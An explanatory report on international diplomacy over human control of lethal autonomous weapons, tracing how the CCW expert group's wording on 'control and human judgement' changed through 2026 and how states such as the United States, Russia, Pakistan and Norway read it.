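# How states differ over human control of autonomous weapons, and what this means for verifying compliance

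## Human control over autonomous weapons: the idea, the talks and the states involved

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, finds and attacks a target without anyone choosing that particular target. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, though states still dispute the definition. Since 2014 governments have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, but nearly every state in the talks holds that humans must keep ultimate control over the use of force. They disagree about what a state must do to meet that condition.

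"Ultimate human control" is shorthand rather than a treaty term. The idea appears in several wordings, which different groups of states have endorsed in different forums, mostly without legal effect.

### From activation to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area before diving on a target. A soldier might launch one to search ten kilometres of road for armoured vehicles over the next half-hour. The munition's software compares sensor readings of the ground with a stored target profile, the set of characteristics it treats as marking a target, which might be a certain shape and heat pattern. When the match is close enough, the munition dives. The soldier chose the kind of target, the area and the time, but no person chose the particular vehicle. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent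 the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the video feed, picks the target and fires. The aircraft may hold its altitude or follow a road by itself, but that autonomy does not affect whom it kills. With different software and settings, the same aircraft can pick targets and fire on them without an operator.

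Software that recommends targets sifts intercepted calls or satellite images and lists possible targets. An officer must still accept a suggestion and order an attack with a separate weapon. An officer who approves each suggestion within seconds may be exercising very little judgement but, unlike with the loitering munition, a person still decides whether to attack each individual target.

### Judgement, control and the law on attacks

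Here, human judgement means a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful and justified. Human control means the practical ability to act on that assessment by setting limits on an attack, or by starting, changing or stopping it. A person can have one without the other. A commander may correctly judge that a fuel depot is a lawful target but have no way to recall the weapon when a bus pulls in twenty minutes later. An operator may have an abort button but be unable to assess the attack because they can't see what the weapon is approaching. The choice of word therefore matters in the talks, and in March 2026 the US delegation opposed the term "human control" altogether.

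The legal yardstick for both is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules bear directly on attacks:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
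- **Precautions:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

People apply these rules to specific circumstances. Proportionality in particular cannot be decided once for a type of target, because a tank in an empty field and the same tank beside a school need separate assessments. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the assessment in advance, based on a forecast of what the weapon will encounter. Much of the disagreement between states begins with how good that forecast must be and what the user must be able to do when it turns out wrong.

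IHL also provides for a legal review of new weapons before they are fielded. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

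### The Convention and its consensus rule

The CCW consists of a framework treaty and five protocols, each on a class of weapon or its remnants. A state joins by accepting the framework and at least two protocols, and a protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. Binding rules on autonomous weapons could take the form of a sixth protocol. The parties did something similar in 1995, when they prohibited blinding laser weapons. The CCW has no inspectors or standing body to verify that parties comply.

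Its 128 parties meet every year and hold a Review Conference about every five years. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, which is open to every party despite its name. The Group's latest mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, required the Group to work and adopt its report by consensus. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political document, so states that wanted opposite outcomes could draft the same text. According to the transcript of an official account to the UN, the Group spent 30 days of formal meetings on this, ten a year from 2024 to 2026. It adopted the elements in September 2026, and in November the Review Conference agreed on further talks but left their legal outcome open.

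Consensus in the CCW means that no party formally objects, so a single state can block a text that all the others support. An agreed text may therefore differ considerably from what most states want. States frustrated by this can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a total ban on anti-personnel mines did with the Ottawa Treaty after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune, notes that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider the same course for autonomous weapons. However, the main military powers may not join a treaty negotiated this way.

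### One idea in several formulas

The table lists the main formulas other than those in the 2026 elements. REAIM is a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The US-led Political Declaration is a separate initiative that Washington announced at the first summit.

| Forum | Date | Wording on the human role | Supporting states | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
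| CCW, eleven guiding principles | 2019 | Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons; human–machine interaction should ensure compliance with international law | All CCW parties, by consensus | Not binding |
| US-led Political Declaration | 2023 | Military use of AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" | 58 by November 2024 | Not binding |
| REAIM, The Hague | February 2023 | Human oversight of military AI, and human responsibility for decisions | 57 | Not binding |
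| REAIM, Seoul | September 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force | About 60 | Not binding |
| REAIM, A Coruña | February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons; clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 attending | Not binding |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Yearly, 2023–2026 | "The role of humans in the use of force" as a subject for states' views (2023); a call to complete the CCW elements "with a view to future negotiation" (2025) | In the Assembly: 152 (2023), 166 (2024), 164 (2025). In committee: 163 (2026, a campaign group's figure) | Recommendations |
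| US account of the Trump–Xi talks | November 2026 | Humans "always" involved in military decisions; no autonomy for "major military actions" | 2, by the US account | Oral statement |
| Chinese account of the same talks | November 2026 | AI "always under human control" | 2, by the Chinese account | Not binding |

The most widely accepted wording in the table is about responsibility, which is a weaker idea than control because a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that nobody can recall. The Seoul text comes closest to naming both judgement and control over force, but China did not endorse it, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the A Coruña text. Russia took no part in these summit outcomes. Of the forums that have adopted a text, only the CCW has had the support of China, Russia and the United States.

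The General Assembly can act by majority, so its votes gauge opinion better than a consensus text does, as long as committee and plenary votes are compared separately. Each draft goes first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, and then to the full Assembly. In the committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) put the committee's yes votes at 156 in 2025, and its headline figure for October 2026 is 163, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In the plenary, yes votes rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous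 weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Comparing the committee's 164 in 2023 with the plenary's 166 in 2024 would hide the drop to 152 in the 2023 plenary, which was probably due more to absences than to states changing their minds.

A yes vote is also a poor guide to a state's view of a treaty. For 2023, CADE lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as opponents, and China, Israel and Türkiye among the abstainers. The United States and the United Kingdom are on neither list, though both are sceptical of new binding law. Some of the clearest language on principle came from Egypt's representative, who said when explaining a vote that no algorithm should have "full control" over a decision to kill or injure people, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That wording leaves open how much partial control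 an algorithm may have.

The newest and least detailed statements on human control came after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a longer version, which adds that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The two parts set different thresholds, since an autonomous strike on one lorry is a military decision, but few officers would call it a major military action. It is also unclear whether a munition with a simple image-matching program counts as SI.

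China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian systems, and it has less to do with weapons. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no written statement from the talks that included the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. For now, the understanding shows little more than that both governments find the phrase acceptable.

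### Where states stand on new law

States that accept the Geneva process fall into three groups. Some seek a binding treaty, some are willing to negotiate without settling the legal form first, and some accept the forum and its text but oppose new binding law. Most available counts of states come from campaigners, and these counts do not all measure the same thing.

Treaty supporters are the largest group. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 130 states have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. This count, from the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, is cumulative and worldwide, so it does not represent 130 votes among the CCW's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure for the November 2026 Review Conference. Reuters,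 in The Express Tribune, put the number at around 100.

Fewer states backed a timetable. On 22 October 2026, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a blog post relaying a report in The Guardian.

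The states willing to leave the legal form open are harder to count because they sign many of the same statements as treaty supporters. Brazil's joint statement of September 2026, backed by 47 states, supported negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying a treaty. From all such statements, Automated Decision Research counts 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The total was 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the statements counted included one by the African Group, and four more joined in September. Some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a legal instrument and so belong in the middle group, but the campaign does not give their number.

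Its tally of the 26 delegations that spoke most often in March 2026 gives a rough idea of the split: 13 supported a legally binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had declared no position, which does not necessarily mean they are open to one. The sample leans towards states with large armed forces or strong views, and Russia spoke most often.

The United States, Russia and Israel lead the opposition to new binding law. They argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), the Russian newspaper's summary of an agency report from the eve of the Review Conference. The United States wanted a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding document, while Russia had not yet published an official position. The United Kingdom, which did not join the Irish-led call, has also argued that existing law is enough. None of these governments has withdrawn from the CCW,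 and all of them allowed the September 2026 elements to pass.

China is hard to place in any such grouping. It has backed a binding agreement in the CCW, but has proposed a definition of autonomous weapons so narrow that a ban would not cover much of the AI-enabled equipment it is developing. Counting China as a treaty supporter accurately reflects the legal form it has endorsed, but gives little indication of which weapons it would give up.

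## How states agreed a common wording in 2026, and what they left out

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026. In the second session of 2024 he proposed that delegations work from a single draft, the rolling text, which he revised as the talks went on. It sorted the possible elements of an instrument into numbered "boxes", including Box II on the applicable law and Box III on prohibitions and requirements. In July 2026 he turned the text into a draft report with numbered paragraphs. The passage on human control therefore changed number several times, as well as wording.

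The table follows that passage from draft to draft. UNODA lists the dates of the 2026 versions.

| Version | Place of the passage | Wording on the human role | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Among the prohibitions | A prohibition on LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Starting point |
| 12 May 2025 | Box II | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgement comes first |
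| 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraphs 6 and 7 | The same phrase, now "needed to ensure" compliance with the law; states "should" ensure it through five measures | Passage joins the prohibitions and requirements |
| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text | "Human judgement and control" needed for lawful use | "Context-appropriate" goes |
| 7 July 2026, draft report | Paragraph 36 | "Human judgement and control", which does not necessarily mean constant direct human control | Clarification about constant control |
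| Chair's suggestions for the final week | Paragraphs 36 to 38 | "Control and human judgement"; people exercise control "directly or indirectly" | Order reversed; context and measures in separate paragraphs |
| 3 September 2026, revised draft report | Paragraphs 35 to 37 | A version based on the previous evening's talks | Passage renumbered and aligned with the CCW's preamble |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 | Numbering shifts again | "Control and human judgement", to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict | Reversed order stands |

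The largest change came early. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate without human control and judgement. A state could have broken that rule even if all its attacks were otherwise lawful. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) instead prohibited weapons and attacks that humanitarian law already forbids, such as inherently indiscriminate weapons, and made human judgement and control a means of complying with that law.

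Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that the December draft moved the phrase from Box II to Box III. It now stood beside the practical measures that were meant to give it content:

- a person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations
- those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
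- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself
- the weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects

The word "should" made these measures weaker than the prohibitions above them, but a critic of a particular weapon could still have checked the weapon against each one.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Campaigners had promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013, and many supporters of a treaty had adopted it. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only, but no one had agreed how much knowledge or influence made control meaningful. States that considered existing law sufficient suspected that the phrase would create a new legal standard.

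The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" met several of these objections. US policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while treaty supporters wanted the word "control". The compromise included both "judgement" and "control", and "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of control to vary. For example, a ship's crew defending itself against missiles on the open sea might need less control over each shot than a unit using loitering munitions near a town. But the new phrase less clearly ruled out control in name only, since a state could always argue that very little control was appropriate in the circumstances.

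Even the negotiators needed the phrase explained. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper by the Chair on its meaning, and delegations held an online consultation on it on 28 May 2025. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, reports that Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom were among those that backed it there. Brazil is a leading advocate of negotiations and the United Kingdom is sceptical of new law, so the phrase had some of the broad support that a compromise needs.

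Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Israel's delegation later explained that presenting "human judgment and control" as a single concept could suggest continuing human control over the weapon while it operates. Israel believes people can also exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia's delegate repeated this at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United States objected to the term "human control" itself.

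By 5 June 2026 the text no longer used "context-appropriate" to qualify "human judgement and control". Treaty supporters had accepted the adjective as a concession, and the phrase is stricter without it. However, the Chair's proposal for the final week had a separate paragraph on context, which included the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon among the factors to consider. That paragraph restored much of the flexibility, and Canada's delegation defended it for that reason.

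Treaty supporters had been ready to negotiate from an earlier draft. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a "sufficient basis" for negotiations, in a statement quoted by Automated Decision Research. That draft still contained the longer phrase and most of the safeguards that were later dropped.

### Which noun is human?

The Chair's proposal for the last week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, reversed the phrase. Delegations had discussed the reversal informally the week before. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records their formal debate in transcripts made by speech-recognition software. The software sometimes makes mistakes, so short quotations from these debates are approximate. In one later meeting, it transcribed the Chair's "control and human judgment" as "controlling human judgment".

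Pakistan had given the clearest account of "judgement" and "control" a year earlier, in September 2025. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 describes it in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article on the threshold for human control. In Pakistan's account, judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken the feasible steps to reduce it. Control is the ability to act on those decisions, including the authority to start an attack, the ability to stop one under way and real power to change its method or target.

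Control of a loitering munition sent to search a road would include limits on area, time and target profile, and a link that lets someone call it off.

Pakistan made two objections to "control and human judgement". One was that "human" applies only to "judgement" in this phrase, whereas in "human judgement and control" it naturally applies to both nouns. Pakistan's delegate said that people always take the control measures: they set the area and duration, choose the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Leaving out "human" before "control" would invite the reading that a machine could control itself. A state might then claim that a munition is under control because its software aborts a dive when it detects a bus, even if no person could intervene.

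The other objection was to the order of the words. Pakistan wanted "judgement" to come first because a commander works out what the law requires before acting on it. The African Group had made the same point in a joint statement. Japan agreed with the African Group but still supported the reversed order, so the order can't have been decisive for every state.

Whether "human" applied to both "control" and "judgement" mattered more than the order of the two nouns. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the Group to apply it to both. The first draft had already done so, with "control" first, in the phrase "human control and judgement". Delegations could have returned to that wording if the order had been the only problem.

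Supporters of the new phrase, though, found it useful because it separated "human" from "control". Israel welcomed the separation because it avoided any suggestion of continuous supervision. The United Kingdom's delegate argued more broadly that armed forces exercise control through many mechanisms, some governing people and some governing equipment, and that humans operate only some of them. The United Kingdom cared most that a person should make the legal judgement and that measures of control should give effect to it.

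The British argument is a reasonable description of how armed forces work. A software boundary that keeps a munition out of a town controls where it flies, as do testing and maintenance rules. Pakistan could reply that people set the boundary and write the rules, so these are indirect forms of human control. The two delegations might well agree about the boundary, but they would be more likely to disagree about a weapon whose manufacturer set its limits months earlier and which the commander on the day could neither adjust nor stop. Putting "human" in front of both nouns makes it harder to present such a weapon as controlled.

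Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the new order because the next sentence in the Chair's draft stated that human beings exercise the control. Colombia read that sentence the same way. Canada also preferred the original but said it could support the new phrase if the second part of the paragraph stayed. These delegations now relied on the sentence that followed for much of the protection they had seen in the adjective.

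States disputed that sentence. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of an attack that the weapon's use would comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan objected to "provided", because a state might satisfy the paragraph by making a careful forecast in advance, even if it could not constrain or stop the weapon afterwards. Norway also feared that a single assessment before activation would be enough. Israel wanted to delete the reference to a human determination and require only that the use comply with the law.

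Ireland proposed a compromise under which people would not need constant direct control, but would have to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Pakistan supported this approach, as did Norway with some changes. Singapore doubted that it could work in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, leaving a person no time to intervene. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant supervision, only that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law called for one.

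Norway strongly preferred "human judgement and control", which its delegate said was already a major concession, but it would accept the reverse order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance. The ICRC took no clear side on the order. Its delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. This would allow indirect control, but not a weapon whose effects its user could not limit.

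### The last two days

On Thursday 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft report. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegations that the human-control paragraph, now number 35, reflected the previous evening's discussions. The paragraph before it used wording from the CCW's preamble, which refers to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had suggested similar wording. The December 2025 draft had referred more broadly to "international law, in particular IHL", and Pakistan wanted to keep the broader wording because questions such as state responsibility go beyond the rules on targeting. Norway thought the two versions meant much the same thing.

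Many delegations accepted the revised draft with regrets. Switzerland's delegate called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against any further dilution. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept it unchanged. India's delegate found the paragraphs on the human role "in a good shape", while Pakistan's said paragraph 35 still needed work, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon. Norway's delegate spoke of a "razor-thin landing zone" and said the country would find it hard to support anything weaker.

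Such compromises were easier because the Group was not negotiating a treaty, as France and Portugal both reminded other delegations. Supporters of strong rules could hope to regain in later negotiations what they had conceded, and opponents could accept wording they disliked without taking on an obligation. That evening, delegations discussed the four paragraphs on lawful use and the human role as one package in an informal meeting, and there is no public record of who conceded what.

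On Friday, the Chair recorded how the Group understood its description of LAWS in paragraph 25. Türkiye then gave its own reading of the elements before they were adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the elements should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The statement binds no other state, but it shows how a government could join the consensus while denying that the phrase added anything to existing law.

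The Chair then proposed to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially missing it, and asked delegations to return at half past seven. The Group adopted its report by consensus. The official date of adoption is Friday 4 September, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. The text became public on 14 September.

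The adopted passage calls for control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", as the Chair put it when he presented the report to the preparatory meeting. It also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and lists relevant measures. On Friday evening Türkiye's delegate gave the paragraph numbers as 36 for those measures and 37 for the legal reviews, each one less than the day before. By that numbering, the main paragraph had probably become number 34.

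Delegations never settled what "judgment" or "control" meant. Norway's delegate said during the week that it would have been better to build a common understanding of "human judgment and control", including what it did not mean. Delegations disagreed about, among other things, how little a person can do and still exercise control indirectly, and whether someone must make a fresh determination for every use. The ICRC pointed out that the measures in the Chair's draft set no maximum area or duration, but still regarded them as a minimum. Israel, South Korea and the United States saw them as examples from which a state could choose. The Chair's introductory wording did not settle whether states had to adopt every measure. Norway considered this wording "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

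In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, though he asked in the title whether the Group had reached "consensus without agreement". He was writing about paragraph 25, but his question applies at least as well to the passage on human control.

### Safeguards that disappeared

Hankyoreh 21 compared the June draft with the published report and found that the Group had removed several safeguards:

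- **Unforeseeable effects:** a prohibition on using LAWS when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires.
- **Manufacture and transfer:** a commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that no one can use lawfully.
- **Technical qualities:** a provision that LAWS should be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.
- **Number of engagements:** a limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously.
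- **Changes during a mission:** a rule against material changes to targets or mission parameters unless a person makes or authorises them.
- **Modified weapons:** a review of later changes that affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

The Chair's proposal for the final week left out the limit on engagements, and Portugal, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for its return. On Thursday the Chair also removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, because some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the removal.

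Most of the other provisions that were later lost were still in the draft on Thursday afternoon, when Peru's delegate welcomed the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 33, the review of modified weapons and the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability. The rule on changes during a mission seems to have lasted even longer. Türkiye was still explaining how it read paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, on Friday evening, so the Group must have cut or rewritten that rule in its last hours. Several of the losses therefore came after many delegations had warned against disturbing the balance.

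This timing supports Austria's complaint at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The recorded objections came mainly from India, Israel, Russia and the United States, and concerned unclear terms, repetition and the limits of existing law. Without a record of the informal talks, it is impossible to match each deletion to the state that insisted on it.

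The omissions also affect the human-control passage, because a requirement for control means more when the same document states what people must be able to foresee and limits how many times a weapon may attack before someone authorises it again. The final report keeps a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

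### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the CCW's parties consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the Group would continue. The second task was harder for the Review Conference, which met in Geneva in the week ending 20 November.

Governments had set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the elements, and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve what the Group had failed to resolve in its last week. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China avoided the question of legal form. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate with broad support that would build on the report, and China asked for one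 acceptable to all.

By the time the conference opened, the main proposals were the Irish-led group's plan for a draft protocol within a year or so and the American plan for five years of non-binding work. Treaty supporters were in the majority, but the conference required consensus, so they could not decide the outcome alone.

On 20 November the parties gave the Group two more years. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the Group will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) was similarly sober about the result.

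Neither side got the mandate it wanted. Treaty supporters obtained a much shorter timetable than the American one and kept a protocol possible, but failed to make it the agreed goal. The United States avoided a commitment to negotiate binding rules but did not persuade the parties to rule them out. If the Group keeps to its usual practice, its recommendation on legal form will also need consensus. A single party could then block a protocol in 2028, or insist on one and block a recommendation for a non-binding text.

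## Who must exercise control, and when

People make many decisions before an autonomous weapon strikes, some years ahead and others perhaps seconds before impact. In the Chair's wording for the final week of talks, people exercise control "directly or indirectly", which could cover any of these decisions. States had yet to work out how long before an attack a decision can be made and still count as control of it, and whether the operator, the commander or someone else in the chain of command must make that decision.

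### From design to impact

Take again the loitering munition that searches ten kilometres of road for armoured vehicles.

At the design stage, a weapon's designers decide what its sensors can detect, how its software compares a reading with the target profile, and what it does if it loses its radio link. These choices bind everyone who uses the weapon later. If the designers leave out an abort function, for example, no commander can add one in the field. Tests then show how often the weapon mistakes a lorry for a tank under the conditions on the range. But the designers don't know the road where the weapon will be used or the people who will be on it.

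The authority that accepts a munition into service can rule out a whole kind of use or attach conditions, for example that only trained crews may use it, and only against vehicles. A state normally completes its legal review by this stage. Reviewers look at how forces will normally use the weapon, so their approval can't establish that a particular attack is proportionate.

During mission planning, the commander chooses a specific road, half-hour and target profile, and can check whether there is a school nearby. The commander still has to predict the conditions of the attack. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate pointed out in September 2026 that a state can settle only the intended or expected circumstances of an attack, because the weather may change and the enemy may react.

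At activation, whoever launches the munition can compare the plan with the latest information and call off the launch. After launch, the commander's assessment of the road becomes less reliable over time. It is probably still accurate if the munition finds a match in the second minute, but it may not be by the twenty-ninth.

An operator who has a working communications link and a usable image of the area can recall a munition in flight or send it to another stretch of road. But jamming may cut the link, and an operator watching twenty munitions may notice a bus on the road too late to intervene.

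During an engagement, a person can approve or veto an attack on the vehicle that the software has picked. They can see what the planners had to predict, but may have only a few seconds and a poor image. Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer abort the attack. An autonomous weapon's software could still abort it, she said. The software would then be applying a rule that people wrote much earlier.

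Knowledge of the actual target improves with each stage, but there is less time and there are fewer ways to act on it. Neither the first stage nor the last is obviously the right place to require a human decision.

### The Chair's questions in 2025

The Chair circulated three questions with his May 2025 background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He asked whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. If it does not, he asked whether people could exercise control more indirectly in some situations, for instance before the weapon selects a target. He also asked which factors should determine the amount and timing of control. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that he had already put these questions to delegations in March.

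Human Rights Watch took the paper to imply that a kill switch is a form of direct control and preset parameters a form of indirect control. It complained that the paper left the terms "direct" and "indirect" control unclear, and argued that neither measure guarantees much by itself. A kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it, and preset parameters become less useful the further ahead someone sets them.

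Varella reports that at the online consultation on 28 May, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said the law does not always require direct control. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. Austria saw indirect control as a different quality of control that need not come before the engagement. For example, an operator who redraws a munition's search area halfway through its flight controls it indirectly but late. The Chair's second question had conflated indirect control with early control, and many delegations continued to do so in 2026.

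Eleven European states submitted a joint working paper on the "human element" in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will, they were Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. By September 2026 these states agreed that people need not exercise constant direct control, but they no longer shared a view on what should happen after launch. Norway wanted people to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever circumstances changed. Ireland proposed a requirement lasting "throughout the operation of the system". Germany and Finland thought this went too far, Denmark found it particularly promising, and Spain would consider it only if it gained broad support.

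### Ten national readings

None of the ten states in the table asked for constant direct human control in September 2026. They disagreed about which earlier decisions count as human control and what a person must still be able to do once the weapon is running. The entries come from the United Nations transcripts for 1 September, with some details from the 2025 consultation.

| State | Decisions that count as control | What must remain possible after launch |
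|---|---|---|
| United States | Measures before or during use, including automated ones | Redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement where feasible |
| Russia | Direct or indirect control, in whatever form the state chooses | Nothing fixed; timely intervention and deactivation are options |
| China | Human control, with judgement as a part of it | Deactivation or self-destruction, if developers saw a need for it |
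| United Kingdom | Measures across the life cycle that carry out a person's legal judgement | Whatever the law requires in the circumstances |
| France | Programming, mission limits and deployment | Monitoring reliability; in some situations deactivation, if feasible |
| India | Good-faith judgement based on the information available | Depends on the design, since timely deactivation is not always possible |
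| Türkiye | Mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand | No constant control; the weapon may continue if communications fail |
| Pakistan | Limits that people set, together with a lasting ability to act | Giving effect to a human judgement |
| Austria | Control during both development and engagement | Reassessment when circumstances change |
| Brazil | Direct or indirect control, depending on the context | Giving effect to a human judgement, since a prior assessment is not enough |

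Several of these positions are compatible as worded. The United States and Pakistan both said that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, and Pakistan's delegate remarked on how close the two positions were. In Pakistan's view, the difference was whether the rule required care or capacity. A commander who planned diligently has met a rule that requires only care, whatever the weapon was able to do afterwards, but under a rule that requires capacity, the commander also needs some means of acting on a judgement.

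### Every stage, or any stage

States differ in what they mean by control over a weapon's "life cycle". The European Union told the Group that human judgement and control must last through the whole life cycle, and Egypt proposed the same requirement in March 2026. On this reading, careful design supplements control during the attack. Israel and Czechia mentioned the early stages for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that people can exercise judgement well before an engagement. Czechia's delegate included legal review, testing and preparation for deployment among the relevant stages.

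The weakness of the second reading is that, if a decision at any stage is enough, a government can answer a question about a particular attack by pointing to its test programme, even if nobody could influence the weapon on the day of the attack. Cameroon's delegate addressed the opposite problem when he said that human control should run through the conduct of hostilities rather than be a single act at the moment of launching.

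Czechia partly met the objection by requiring people to make the legal assessment of when a category of targets may be attacked, and to decide to use the weapon in a particular operational context. Software may still recognise and classify objects. This rules out an autonomous system choosing a mission and sending another weapon on it, but the last human decision can still come before launch.

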